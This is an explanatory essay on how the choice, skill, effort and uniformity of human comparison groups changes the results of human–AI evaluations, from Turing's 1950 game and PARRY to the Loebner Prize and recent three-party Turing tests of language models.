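# How the human comparison group changes the results of human–AI evaluations

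## What a human baseline is and how it can vary

Many claims about artificial intelligence (AI) compare it with people, such as the claim that a chatbot passes for a human in conversation or that a program translates as well as a professional. Every such claim depends on a *human baseline*, the measured performance or behaviour of the people researchers compare with the AI. These people are the *comparison group*, and if researchers replace experts with novices, or attentive volunteers with bored ones, the same software can go from losing to winning.

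Researchers compare people and machines in three main ways. In an *indistinguishability test*, judges try to tell human from machine, and the machine passes if they cannot do so reliably. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which a judge called the *interrogator* puts typed questions to hidden *witnesses*, human or machine. In a quality comparison, judges look at two pieces of work, such as two translations of the same news article, and rate each one or choose the better. Claims of *human parity*, meaning that a system's output is as good as that of a stated human group, often rest on such ratings. In the third method, researchers give people and the machine the same test and score both against the same answer key.

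When judges choose between a human and a machine in each pair, the result is usually reported as a *win rate*, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the machine, either as the better work or as the human. Win rates are compared with 50%, the rate expected from guessing. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported a win rate of 73% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

A *judge* is the person or program that rates the outputs or decides which one is human. Judges are easy to confuse with the comparison group, because both can be people and both affect the result. A sharper interrogator lowers the machine's win rate, but so does a more convincing human witness, and you can't tell from the win rate alone which one caused the drop. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, the same participants took turns as interrogator and witness. If the machine's win rate is lower with students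 than with online workers, the students may be better at questioning, better at seeming human, or both.

### Conformity, expertise, effort and resources

*Conformity* is how closely the members of the group behave like one another or keep to a set script or role. Call-centre staff who read from the same card have a lot of it, and guests at a dinner party have little. *Expertise* is how much skill or knowledge the group has in the exact task tested, and "exact" matters here: someone who has spoken two languages since childhood may never have translated a contract. *Effort* covers the time, attention and motivation that people bring. The same person will fill in a customer survey on a crowded train in one way and sit a driving theory exam in quite another. *Resources* are the tools, reference works, colleagues or AI help that people may use, as when a school allows calculators in one maths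 paper and forbids them in the next. (The physicians who scored 20% in a Microsoft comparison on hard diagnostic cases worked without textbooks or colleagues.)

### The same conditions do not make people alike

In a *standardized baseline*, researchers fix and report the recruitment method, instructions, time allowed, pay and resources so that others can repeat it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations in model reports, AI developers should state how they recruited participants, how many took part, what qualifications the participants had and under what conditions they worked.

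A standardized procedure does not make the people in a comparison group behave uniformly (with high conformity). In a driving test, every candidate faces the same rules and the same marking sheet, but candidates still drive very differently. People can also behave uniformly without a standardized procedure, as when a football crowd sings one song.

A human baseline can change with the conditions under which people are tested. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people and 20 AI models on 960 image questions from ten existing benchmarks. The people worked under four conditions, which varied whether they saw the image for 80 milliseconds or as long as they liked, and whether they read the question only after the image or also before it. Online participants who saw the image briefly and read the question only afterwards answered 66.9% correctly, compared with 81.0% for those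 who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time. Thirteen of the 20 models scored higher than the first group, but only six scored higher than the second.

Changing the procedure moved the baseline by 14 points, even though the questions stayed the same. In the most favourable condition, where the question came first and there was no time limit, participants still agreed unanimously on only 44.8% of the items.

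A repeatable baseline can still be low. On V\*, a benchmark that depends on small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues' participants reached 60.6% in their best condition, even though they had only two answers to choose from. They probably scored lower because they could not zoom in, though the comparison is rough because it covers a sample of 96 items. The researchers call their recommended protocol "a standardized reference, not a human ceiling".

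Researchers must also decide whether people and models should work under identical conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and access to tools. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common breach of that rule, in which people get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models get none. Identical conditions can be difficult to arrange, however. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, a study of pronouns, Hartmann (2026) gave ten practice items to people but not to the models, reasoning that the items mostly taught people how to use the interface. That decision seems reasonable, but a critic could fairly call it unequal treatment.

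### Three invented examples

The numbers in these three examples are made up. They isolate one property of the group at a time.

The mix of novices and experts in a comparison group can change whether a model scores above or below the human average. Suppose novices score 40 on a test, experts score 80 and a model scores 70, so the model beats every novice and loses to every expert. If a share *p* of the group are experts, the group's mean score is 40 + 40*p*, which equals the model's score when *p* = 0.75. If half the group are experts, the mean is 60 and the model looks better than human. If 90% are experts, the mean is 76 and the model looks worse. The choice of average matters too. If 60% of the group are experts, the model is above the mean of 64 but below the median (the score of the person in the middle), which is 80.

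The effort human witnesses make can change the result of a Turing test. Suppose judges pick the machine as the human 80% of the time when the human witness is careless, for example by sending one-word replies, and 40% of the time when the witness is careful. If a share *c* of the witnesses are careless, the machine's win rate is 0.4 + 0.4*c*. When a quarter of them are careless, the win rate is 50%, and a machine that judges could otherwise detect appears indistinguishable from people. When half are careless, the win rate is 60%, and the machine appears more human than the witnesses.

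Researchers try to limit low effort among participants. Kang and colleagues accepted people who failed at most two of eight attention checks, and 84 of the 100 people in their main online group passed all eight. Low effort may not always help the machine, because hurried people make many typing errors, and one of Jones and Bergen's interrogators gave a typing error as a reason for the verdict.

**Conformity.** This example needs a little probability. A judge sees one reply at a time, and human and machine are equally likely to have written it. Suppose there are only three types of reply, and that the machine and two possible comparison groups use them in these proportions:

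| Source | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Scripted human group | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Varied human group | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The best possible judge knows all the proportions and always names the likelier source. Such a judge errs only when the less likely source happens to have written the reply, so each type of reply adds half of the smaller of its two probabilities to the error rate. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through the sum, a standard result of statistical decision theory. The lowest achievable error is ½(1 − TV), and the judge is therefore right with probability

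½ + TV/2.

TV, the *total variation distance* between the human and machine distributions, is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each reply. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no reply in common.

The total variation distance (TV) between the machine and the scripted group is 0, so even the best judge is right only half the time. For the varied group, TV is ½(0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.5, and the best judge is right 75% of the time. That judge answers "machine" to every reply A and "human" to everything else, which correctly identifies 90% of the machine's replies and 60% of the human ones. The machine behaves the same way in both comparisons, but the judge can't detect it in the first because the humans were asked to keep to a script.

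How easily a judge can detect the machine depends on how closely the human group's habits match the machine's, so a uniform group does not always help the machine. If the roles are swapped, so that the machine varies at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and the people keep to the script at (0.9, 0.1, 0), the distance is still 0.5 and the best judge is still right 75% of the time. A varied human group with the machine's own proportions would have made the machine undetectable.

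The formula gives the maximum accuracy a judge can reach from a single reply. A judge who sees a human reply and a machine reply side by side can do slightly better with the same numbers (76.5%), and a long conversation can provide even more evidence. Real judges may do much worse than the maximum because they know how people talk but not how the machine does. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, illustrate this with a machine that can produce only one sentence, an ordinary human one. A judge cannot detect this machine by checking whether each sentence could have come from a human.

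The same weakness appeared in an experiment with a headline-writing model set to favour its most probable wordings. Its headlines looked fine individually but lacked variety. A classifier tried to tell them from human-written headlines using people's ratings of how typical each one seemed, and it was wrong 46% of the time, close to guessing. Adding the model's own probabilities exposed the lack of variety and cut the error rate to 13%.

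This makes the two versions of the conformity example less symmetrical than the formula implies. When the human group is varied and the machine keeps giving reply A, a judge who knows only how people reply has no reason to suspect the machine, because A is also the most common human reply. If the human group is scripted instead, the same judge can catch a varied machine when it gives reply C, because no human in the test ever writes that reply.

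Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Several early detectors relied on how predictable a text was, and people writing in a second language may keep to familiar words and constructions, which makes their prose more like a machine's. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. By contrast, detectors built for one standardized set of graduate admission essays separated human from ChatGPT writing almost perfectly. Schnell's explanation is that human writing has no single distribution, so a detector's measured accuracy applies to the writers and conditions it was tested on.

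### Average, expert or best human

The phrase "human level" doesn't specify which people an AI is being compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is ill-defined as a standard because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. This is a fair criticism, but evaluators can address it fairly simply by naming the group and stating whether the bar is its average member, its experts or its best individual.

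Hartmann's pronoun study shows how much human baselines can differ. The task was to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to several people, to nobody in particular or to one specific person. Seventy-three women aged 20 to 27, the group Hartmann expected to do best, each labelled 48 comments, and the AI models labelled 174. The top model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time.

| Human standard | Accuracy |
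|---|---|
| Online workers without declared expertise, average | 69.0% |
| Online workers who declared expertise in English language, average | 68.5% |
| Local linguistics students, average | 80.8% |
| Better-scoring half of the attentive participants, average | 78.5% |
| Majority vote of the students and self-declared experts | 86.2% |
| Best individual | 95.7% |

Kimi K3 scores above every human standard in the table except the last. The best individual's score covers only the comments that person rated, which seem to have been harder than most, since the best model on the same subset reached 89.9%. But the top scorer among 73 people was probably lucky as well as skilled, and might well score a little lower on new comments. Burnell and colleagues mention the sample maximum as a stricter test than the 99th percentile, but point out that its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

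The table also gives reason to be careful with the word "expert", because online workers who declared expertise did no better than those who did not. Hartmann suspects that the recruitment site's "English language" category did not make clear that it meant linguistics. There were only a handful of students, and their lead, though it looks large, was not statistically significant.

Researchers disagree about which people should set the general standard. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would report what percentage of them a system outperforms. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that researchers too often use whoever is easy to recruit, and they propose the whole world population as the reference group. On their scale, a question's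 difficulty is −log(*p*), where *p* is the share of humanity that would answer it correctly. With base-10 logarithms, one person in a hundred would correctly answer a question at level 2. Because nobody has tested all of humanity, they use a language model to extrapolate from existing samples such as international school tests. This makes the reference group explicit, but the baseline is then partly an AI system's estimate.

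### Turing's 1950 proposal

Alan Turing set an early human baseline in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions while an interrogator tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in a 2004 collection, stresses that the game between man and woman is therefore part of the scoring. If men fooled interrogators in 30% of games, a machine would have to do the same, and the bar would be higher if the men were gifted impersonators. Turing separately predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying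 the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning, but he did not make this the pass mark. In a 1952 radio discussion, as Diane Proudfoot relates in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Turing thought it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred.

Turing's paper leaves the human players largely undefined. It gives the second player the goal of helping the interrogator, and later describes that player only as "a man". Turing did not specify the players' age, education or skill at the game, or how hard they should try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that he did not give a number of trials either. He had been more specific two years earlier, in an unpublished report quoted in Łupkowski (2019), *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test*. The report describes a chess-playing forerunner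 of the game in which a person works through the machine's rules by hand, and both the human opponent and the judge were to be "rather poor chess players". A weak opponent plays more like a weak program, and a weak judge is less likely to notice the difference. In 1952 Turing said the judges should not be experts on machines, but the people who later staged the test had to choose the human witnesses themselves.

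## Early contests: PARRY in 1972 and the Loebner Prize in 1991

PARRY, which simulated a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview, was perhaps the first program to face a controlled experiment modelled on Turing's game, according to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994). Its creator, the Stanford psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, took his human witnesses from a psychiatric ward. The choice was reasonable because a model of paranoia should resemble paranoid people, but psychiatrists expect evasive and disconnected replies from such patients, and a program that can't follow a conversation often gives replies like these.

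### PARRY and the paranoid patients

PARRY checked each typed sentence for wording it could class as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. An insult raised a variable for anger, a threat raised one for fear, and both raised a third for mistrust. The program then chose a ready-made reply from a list to fit those levels and the topic. If it recognised nothing in the sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, kept to the old topic or started a new one.

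Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and PARRY by teletype, a typewriter connected to a computer. The researchers did not tell them that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf (1972, *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...*) then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which interview was with the patient. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right (51%). Of 100 computer scientists, 67 replied and 32 were right (48%). With so few replies, the psychiatrists' true success rate could plausibly have been from about 36% to 66%, so the result is compatible with guessing but doesn't rule out some skill.

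These judges could only read other people's interviews. Colby and Hilf conceded that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing asked the questions themselves. Ten psychiatrists questioned a later version, and five of them identified the program, though ten judges are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Colby's draft chapter *Validation* (1974) reports that the human comparison group was only three patients, one of whom took part six times, so one person apparently supplied six of the eight interviews. The ward's chief psychiatrist picked the patients, and Colby sat beside them or typed for them. Some sessions fell through because a patient could not or would not take part, so the baseline came from patients well enough to hold a typed conversation. An assistant corrected the interviewers' typing errors before they reached PARRY, but nobody did this for the patients.

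### Why strange answers did not expose the program

*Validation* prints the comments that psychiatrists made during the interviews. One psychiatrist asked whether the "patient" had been trying to avoid the underworld, and PARRY replied that no one has any power over gangsters. The psychiatrist noticed the non-sequitur but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. When another of PARRY's replies made no sense, the same psychiatrist decided that the question "didn't work too well". This interviewer did not know a program was involved, but a judge who did know could have excused the replies in the same way.

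Colby and his colleagues then ran an experiment that shows how easy the test was to pass. They built a version of PARRY that picked its replies at random, whatever the interviewer had typed, and it did as well as the original. Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, paired interviews of this version with interviews of patients and sent them to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who said which was the machine, 34 (49%) were right.

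Psychiatrists could see that the random replies were strange. *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974) reports that, on a scale from 0 to 9 for "thought disorder", they gave the random version an average of 5.94, compared with 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for the patients. They probably read the strangeness as a symptom. The best possible judge, as discussed in the previous section, could have used the differences between the patients' replies and the program's, but these judges did not know which differences pointed to a machine.

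The ratings also suggest that these patients were mostly coherent, which complicates the usual explanation that PARRY passed because paranoid patients talk incoherently. Psychiatrists scored the patients below 1 out of 9 for failing to understand what the interviewer had said. In the interview that Colby and Hilf printed in 1972, the patient believes that the Hell's Angels want him dead, but he follows the doctor's questions and even asks what the doctor means by "reassuring". In the companion interview, PARRY is asked whether it likes the hospital and replies that it doesn't communicate much with others. The test was easier for PARRY more because of what judges would accept from a paranoid patient than because of how the patients actually behaved.

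Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, ridiculed the PARRY experiment in 1974 by announcing a model of infantile autism. Shieber quotes his claim that the model "responds exactly as does an autistic patient", by which Weizenbaum meant that it did not respond at all. It would run on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached. His picture of autism is crude, but his logic holds, because a switched-off machine would pass a test in which the humans are expected to be silent.

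Michael Arbib, another computer scientist, argued against Weizenbaum in print, and Weizenbaum replied. In his own defence, Colby conceded that asking judges to pick out the machine was a weak test, because over a teletype "almost anything is accepted as being human". He relied instead on the ratings. Psychiatrists gave almost every interview with a non-paranoid patient a zero for paranoia, so the teletype alone did not make people seem paranoid. They rated a "strong" version of PARRY as more paranoid than the patients and a "weak" version as less so, as Colby had intended. Weizenbaum's typewriter could not have produced that pattern. This seems a good defence of PARRY as a model of paranoia, but it does not support the claim that experts could not tell the program from a person, since the same was true of the random version.

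### The first Loebner contest

The Loebner Prize, founded by Hugh Loebner, was an annual competition for the most human-like conversation program. It began at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991 with ten judges and six programs. The organisers had planned for four hidden humans, called *confederates*, but rented computers failed, so only two could take part. The organisers had recruited both judges and confederates through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability, and chose people with no special expertise in computer science.

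Shieber, who was a referee in the confederates' room, describes two rules meant to give the programs a chance. Each program or confederate talked about a single topic, such as dry martinis or second-grade school life, and the judges had to keep to it. The judges also had to talk as they would with another person, without "trickery or guile". Each conversation lasted about seven minutes. Afterwards the judges ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were computers and those they thought were people.

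On average the judges ranked both confederates above all six programs. But five of the ten judges placed the winning program, written by Joseph Weintraub, on the human side of the line, and three placed Cynthia Clay, a writer who had chosen Shakespeare as her topic, on the computer side. Shieber and Discover (1992) give the figure of three for Clay, but Seibel, who interviewed her, gives two in *Turing Test, Etc* (1992), as does the contest's organiser, Robert Epstein.

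At least one judge called Clay a computer, reasoning that "[no] human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Hayes and Ford, in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, report that judges took a woman, apparently Clay, for a machine because she wrote long, informative and well-composed paragraphs. These good answers counted against her because the judges expected computers to hold a lot of facts and ordinary people to hold few. The single topic probably made this worse, since the judges saw only the subject she knew best. In an open conversation, she would soon have reached something she knew little about.

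Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", which Shieber notes is a style, not a topic. Nonsense counted as whimsy, so it could hardly give the program away. Shieber calls this strategy "parry's finesse", and Epstein made a similar connection when he told Discover that society accepts nonsense from "wise men, poets, the mentally ill". The ban on trickery also protected the program. When Shieber asked Weintraub at the press conference how he would have unmasked it, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, and then repeating a question several times, both of which the rules forbade.

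PARRY's human rivals were actual paranoid patients, but neither confederate in Boston was being whimsical, so the judges compared Weintraub's program with a whimsical person they had imagined. A later program, Eugene Goostman, used the same kind of cover by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose gaps in English and general knowledge a judge might forgive. Warwick and Shah report in *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* that 33% of its judges failed to identify it as a machine at a 2014 event at the Royal Society in London. The hidden humans at that event had no such persona and had been asked to be themselves.

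The loss of two confederates may also have changed the Boston result. The organisers had told the judges that at least two of the eight were human. Because exactly two were, a judge who mistook Clay for a computer had to classify at least one program as human to reach that minimum. Epstein replied that this could have forced an error in only two cases, and that three of the five judges fooled by Weintraub's program had ranked it above one or both confederates anyway. Even so, two of the eight times a judge mistook a program for a person may have resulted from misjudging a human.

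The judges were poorly prepared. Seibel reports that applicants to be judges talked to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached, and more than half thought it was a person. Rose-Ann San Martino, who became a judge, talked to Clay first and couldn't decide whether she was a person or a computer, because San Martino didn't yet know how well a computer could talk.

### The confederate effect

Researchers call mistaking a human for a machine, as Clay's judges did, the *confederate effect*. Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) lists the results of a later Loebner contest in which judges also took two of the five humans for software. One judge rated the winning program, again by Weintraub, as more human than either of those two.

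The effect matters most when a judge must choose between one human and one machine, as in the experiments behind modern win rates. Each time the machine wins, the judge has also called the human a machine. Hayes and Ford noted in 1995 that a program in such a contest therefore gains as much from a human who seems mechanical as from seeming human itself.

In *Human misidentification in Turing tests* (2015), Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah analysed examples of humans being misidentified, which they had collected at Bletchley Park, the British wartime code-breaking centre, on 23 June 2012. Each judge held two five-minute typed conversations at once, one with a human and one with a machine, and could identify each partner as human or machine, or answer "unsure". The hidden humans received no pay or other incentive. The organisers asked them to be themselves but not to give away who they were.

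That last request may have caused trouble. In one Bletchley Park transcript that Warwick and Shah print, a hidden human claims to have no name, does not recall going to school or working, and denies ever having been to Bletchley Park, where the event was taking place. The judge decided that this was a machine, which Warwick and Shah find defensible. They suggest that the person thought the question about Bletchley Park was about an earlier visit. The person seems to have withheld a name to follow the instructions. If so, the organisers' request made a member of the human comparison group harder to recognise as human.

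Warwick was a hidden human himself, and none of his six judges called him human. One of them typed "I'm good", and Warwick pretended to take "Good" for a surname, as in *The Good Life*, a British television comedy about Tom and Barbara Good. The judge didn't know the programme and judged him definitely a machine. In another transcript, from either Bletchley Park or the Royal Society, a teenage judge made the same mistake about a man who kept mentioning bands and films she may not have known.

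Some people did behave rather like a chatbot. Shah and Warwick's *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* describes an international student at the 2008 Loebner contest who, when asked about his favourite film, asked the judge the same question, and kept responding in this way. The judge called him a machine that had "missed some questions". Warwick and Shah chose all these transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts show how the effect arises but not how common it is.

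### Collins and Kusch on mechanical action

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), the sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch argue that machines match people most easily where people already behave mechanically. They distinguish *mimeomorphic* actions, which people try to carry out with the same behaviour each time, from *polimorphic* actions, whose proper form depends on the social situation. A machine can copy a mimeomorphic action such as dialling a telephone number, as can an outsider who doesn't know what the action is for. Consoling a friend is polimorphic, because words that comfort one person may insult another, and quite different words might work just as well. To perform a polimorphic action, one has to understand the society well enough to know what is appropriate in the situation.

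PARRY fits Collins and Kusch's argument only in part, despite its stock replies and stereotyped patients. The patients were not behaving mechanically, and they mostly answered what the doctor had asked. PARRY often did not, which is the weakness Collins and Kusch would predict. The random version is harder for them to explain, since it copied no regular pattern of conversation and still passed. It passed because the judges no longer required a reply to suit the question. The argument therefore needs to be widened to say that a machine can also match people when judges stop expecting people to respond to context, even if the people still do.

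Weintraub's whimsical program fits the widened version. Clay fits neither version, because much of what she did was polimorphic. She named a different favourite play in each conversation to keep herself interested. When a judge asked why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", she answered "His brooding" and steered back to Shakespeare. No program in the contest could have done that. Perhaps the judges who called her a computer mainly noticed how many facts she knew and reasoned, much as Collins and Kusch might, that a machine can recite facts. But Collins and Kusch's theory is about what machines can copy, which is a different question from whom a judge will take for a machine.

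A proper test would keep the program and the judges the same and change only how mechanically the humans behaved. Colby could have come close by asking judges to tell PARRY from the non-paranoid patients whose interviews he already had, but his reports contain no such comparison. The 2008 student is better evidence for Collins and Kusch, since he handed questions back almost by rote and a judge took him for a machine. Warwick's joke about *The Good Life* was about as far from mechanical as a reply can be, but its usefulness was limited because it worked only for someone who knew the programme. Collins later ran imitation games to find out how much of one another's culture people from different social groups can pick up.

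## Three-party Turing tests with language models

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) drew their human witnesses from a pool of 284 people, compared with three patients in Colby's baseline and two confederates in the first Loebner contest. They matched witnesses with interrogators at random. In a *three-party* test, an interrogator questions a person and a machine at the same time and must decide which is the person. Most of the machines here were large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learns to predict the next word from vast amounts of text. Jones and Bergen released their main results as a preprint in 2025 and added a longer test for the journal version.

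The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, with partners from the same group. The interrogator held two chats side by side, sent the first message in both and had five minutes to choose. The median conversation was eight messages long.

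The machines were GPT-4.5, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were each tested with two *prompts*, the written instructions a model receives before a chat. The short prompt included an instruction to take part in a Turing test and convince the interrogator that the model was human. The *persona prompt* added a character to play, a young and rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Both prompts also contained the rules of the game, recent news, and facts the participants would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the university's current psychology courses.

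| Machine | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate and took LLaMa from losing to winning. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models. They did not select the most convincing students or suggest a character for them to play, so the test compared selected and prompted models with ordinary people who had to work out for themselves how to seem human.

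### Students and online workers

All six versions did worse with students than with Prolific workers. GPT-4.5's gap of six points could easily be chance, but LLaMa's gap of 19 points is about three standard errors if the games are treated as independent. LLaMa's overall win rate of 56% averages a narrow loss with students and a clear win with Prolific workers, so it describes neither group well.

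With the short prompt, the choice of group even changed whether the models passed. Among Prolific workers, neither model's win rate was significantly below 50%, so by the usual standard the interrogators could not reliably tell the models from people. Among students, both win rates were significantly below 50%. Part of this difference comes from sample size, because a model is more likely to pass by this standard when there are fewer games. Each model played only about 70 games with Prolific workers, and in a sample that small, a model with a true win rate of 40% would pass about half the time.

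Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they shared cultural, social and linguistic common ground. A student could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus, and another student would know. This requires an interrogator who knows what to ask and a witness who knows the answer. (Warwick's joke about *The Good Life* failed because the judge lacked that common ground.)

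But the win rates alone can't rule out that students were better interrogators or better witnesses. The researchers compared the two groups' accuracy for each type of question, and students were more accurate on all but one. They took this as a sign that the students were better interrogators whatever they asked. We would expect the same result if the students were better witnesses, because any question works better when the human gives a good answer. The gaps were largest for questions about logic and maths and about current events, which don't depend much on knowing the campus.

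The groups also differed in age, with the students averaging about 21 and the Prolific workers about 39, and the models' prompts were slightly different. Because the students were close to the persona's age, they may have been better than the older workers at noticing when its slang was slightly wrong, though one might have expected the similar age to help it blend in.

Mixed games, in which students question Prolific workers and Prolific workers question students, would help to separate the explanations. Suppose that one explanation accounts for the whole gap between LLaMa's 45% and its 65%. Its win rates in the mixed games should then be roughly these:

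| Cause of the whole gap | Students question Prolific workers | Prolific workers question students |
|---|---|---|
| Students are better interrogators | 45% | 65% |
| Students are better witnesses | 65% | 45% |
| Students share common ground | 65% | 65% |

*Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) kept the witnesses fixed and changed the judges. Fifty students read transcripts of chats in which other students had questioned a single witness. The readers were right 60% of the time and the original interrogators 64%, a difference small enough to be chance. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the readers came from a different population than the interrogators and were 16 points less accurate. They also agreed with the interrogators' verdicts less often (55% of the time, compared with 68% in the student experiment). Readers and interrogators in each experiment judged the same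 witnesses, so better witnesses can't explain the gap between them. This suggests that judges' backgrounds matter, but the evidence comes from comparing two separate experiments, and it doesn't rule out that student witnesses were also more convincing.

### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute test with 205 participants from Prolific, extending the chats to 15 minutes to allow more time for judgment. Nobody could end a game early, and the median conversation grew to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

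The researchers conclude that the original result was not a product of time pressure. That seems right about the 50% mark, but the extra time may still have helped the humans. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate was 65% in the short chats and 56% in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, though neither drop is statistically significant by itself. In the five-minute games, too, interrogators facing LLaMa tended to be more accurate when the game lasted longer. Even if the drops are real, they could have occurred because interrogators had time to probe further or because human witnesses had more chances to write something a machine wouldn't.

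No students took part in the longer test. This is a limitation because LLaMa had already fallen below 50% with students, and they were the group most likely to benefit from ten more minutes.

### What the human witnesses had to gain

The students received course credit and the Prolific workers received payment. Jones and Bergen describe no bonus for witnesses who convinced the interrogator, and they list incentives among the things that future experiments could vary. Participants did not learn the result after each round either, so a witness whom three interrogators in a row had taken for a machine had no way of knowing it. Witnesses did have the goal of persuading the interrogator that they were human, and some people will try hard at a game for its own sake. But a witness who typed "nm u" for five minutes earned as much as one who told a good story. (Other experimenters have paid witnesses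 according to whether the interrogator believed them.)

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) includes the full prompt for an earlier version of the persona, which cast GPT-4 as a low-effort participant. The prompt told the model that it was a Prolific worker on a ten-minute task paying $2.50, that it was "not even really going to try" to convince the interrogator, and that it should never use a full sentence when a word or two would do. Jones and Bergen developed this prompt by studying which ones worked, so interrogators evidently found such a person believable. If many of the real witnesses also wrote short, casual replies, they were easy for the machine to imitate.

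Some human witnesses were unconvincing. In one published game, the interrogator was 100% sure that a human witness was a machine, because the replies were slow and the witness "wouldn't tell me a specific place they grew up". The witness may have been lazy, or just careful about giving personal details to a stranger.

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA partly to check that the interrogators were paying attention. Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%. If ELIZA's 23% win rate had come entirely from guessing, interrogators would have guessed in 46% of its games, since a guesser picks the human half the time. The real share was probably lower, because many interrogators who chose ELIZA gave a reason, such as that an AI would not be so rude.

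Guessing by interrogators can't explain GPT-4.5's 73% win rate, because guessing can't push a win rate above 50%. Careless human witnesses can push it above that level, as in the hypothetical example in the first section.

ELIZA's score is much weaker evidence of whether the witnesses tried, because ELIZA follows a script that turns many statements back into questions, and a person can seem more human than that with very little effort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ELIZA is chosen as the human over a careful witness 15% of the time and over a careless one 35% of the time. Its overall 23% would then fit a group in which 40% of the witnesses were careless. GPT-4o's low score with the short prompt is weak evidence for the same reason, since a bored person's "idk lol" may be enough to seem more human than a polite assistant.

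There is some evidence against the idea that the results were due to human witnesses making little effort. In the 15-minute games, interrogators were no more accurate when the two chats together contained more messages, or when the shorter chat did. If the machines had won because some human witnesses hardly typed, we would expect accuracy to rise with the number of messages. But a witness can send 20 messages without putting much effort into any of them. A better check would be to have independent readers rate the effort in each human witness's replies, without knowing the verdicts, and see whether the machines won mainly against witnesses whose replies were rated low-effort. The transcripts are public, so this would not require a new experiment.

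### Cheap tricks

People often suspect that programs win Turing tests through tricks, such as spelling mistakes and slang that nobody expects from a computer. The effect of the persona prompt supports this suspicion, because GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and ability under both prompts but won only with the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen (2023) had already found in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* that GPT-4 did better with instructions to make more errors. With one character, its success rate was 35% under instructions to make few errors and 50% under instructions to make some. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen also attributes the later wins more to human-like mistakes than to displays of knowledge.

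The interrogators' explanations fit this too. They justified 27% of their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style, and many others by citing how smoothly the conversation went or a feeling they couldn't explain. Only 12% of games included the kind of question about knowledge or reasoning that Turing had imagined.

Jones and Bergen accept that style mattered but argue that it "cannot be the whole story". In a three-party test, the machine competes with a person, so to pass, it must seem more human than half of the people it is compared with. They conclude that a model can't pass by tricks alone, though it might fail for superficial reasons.

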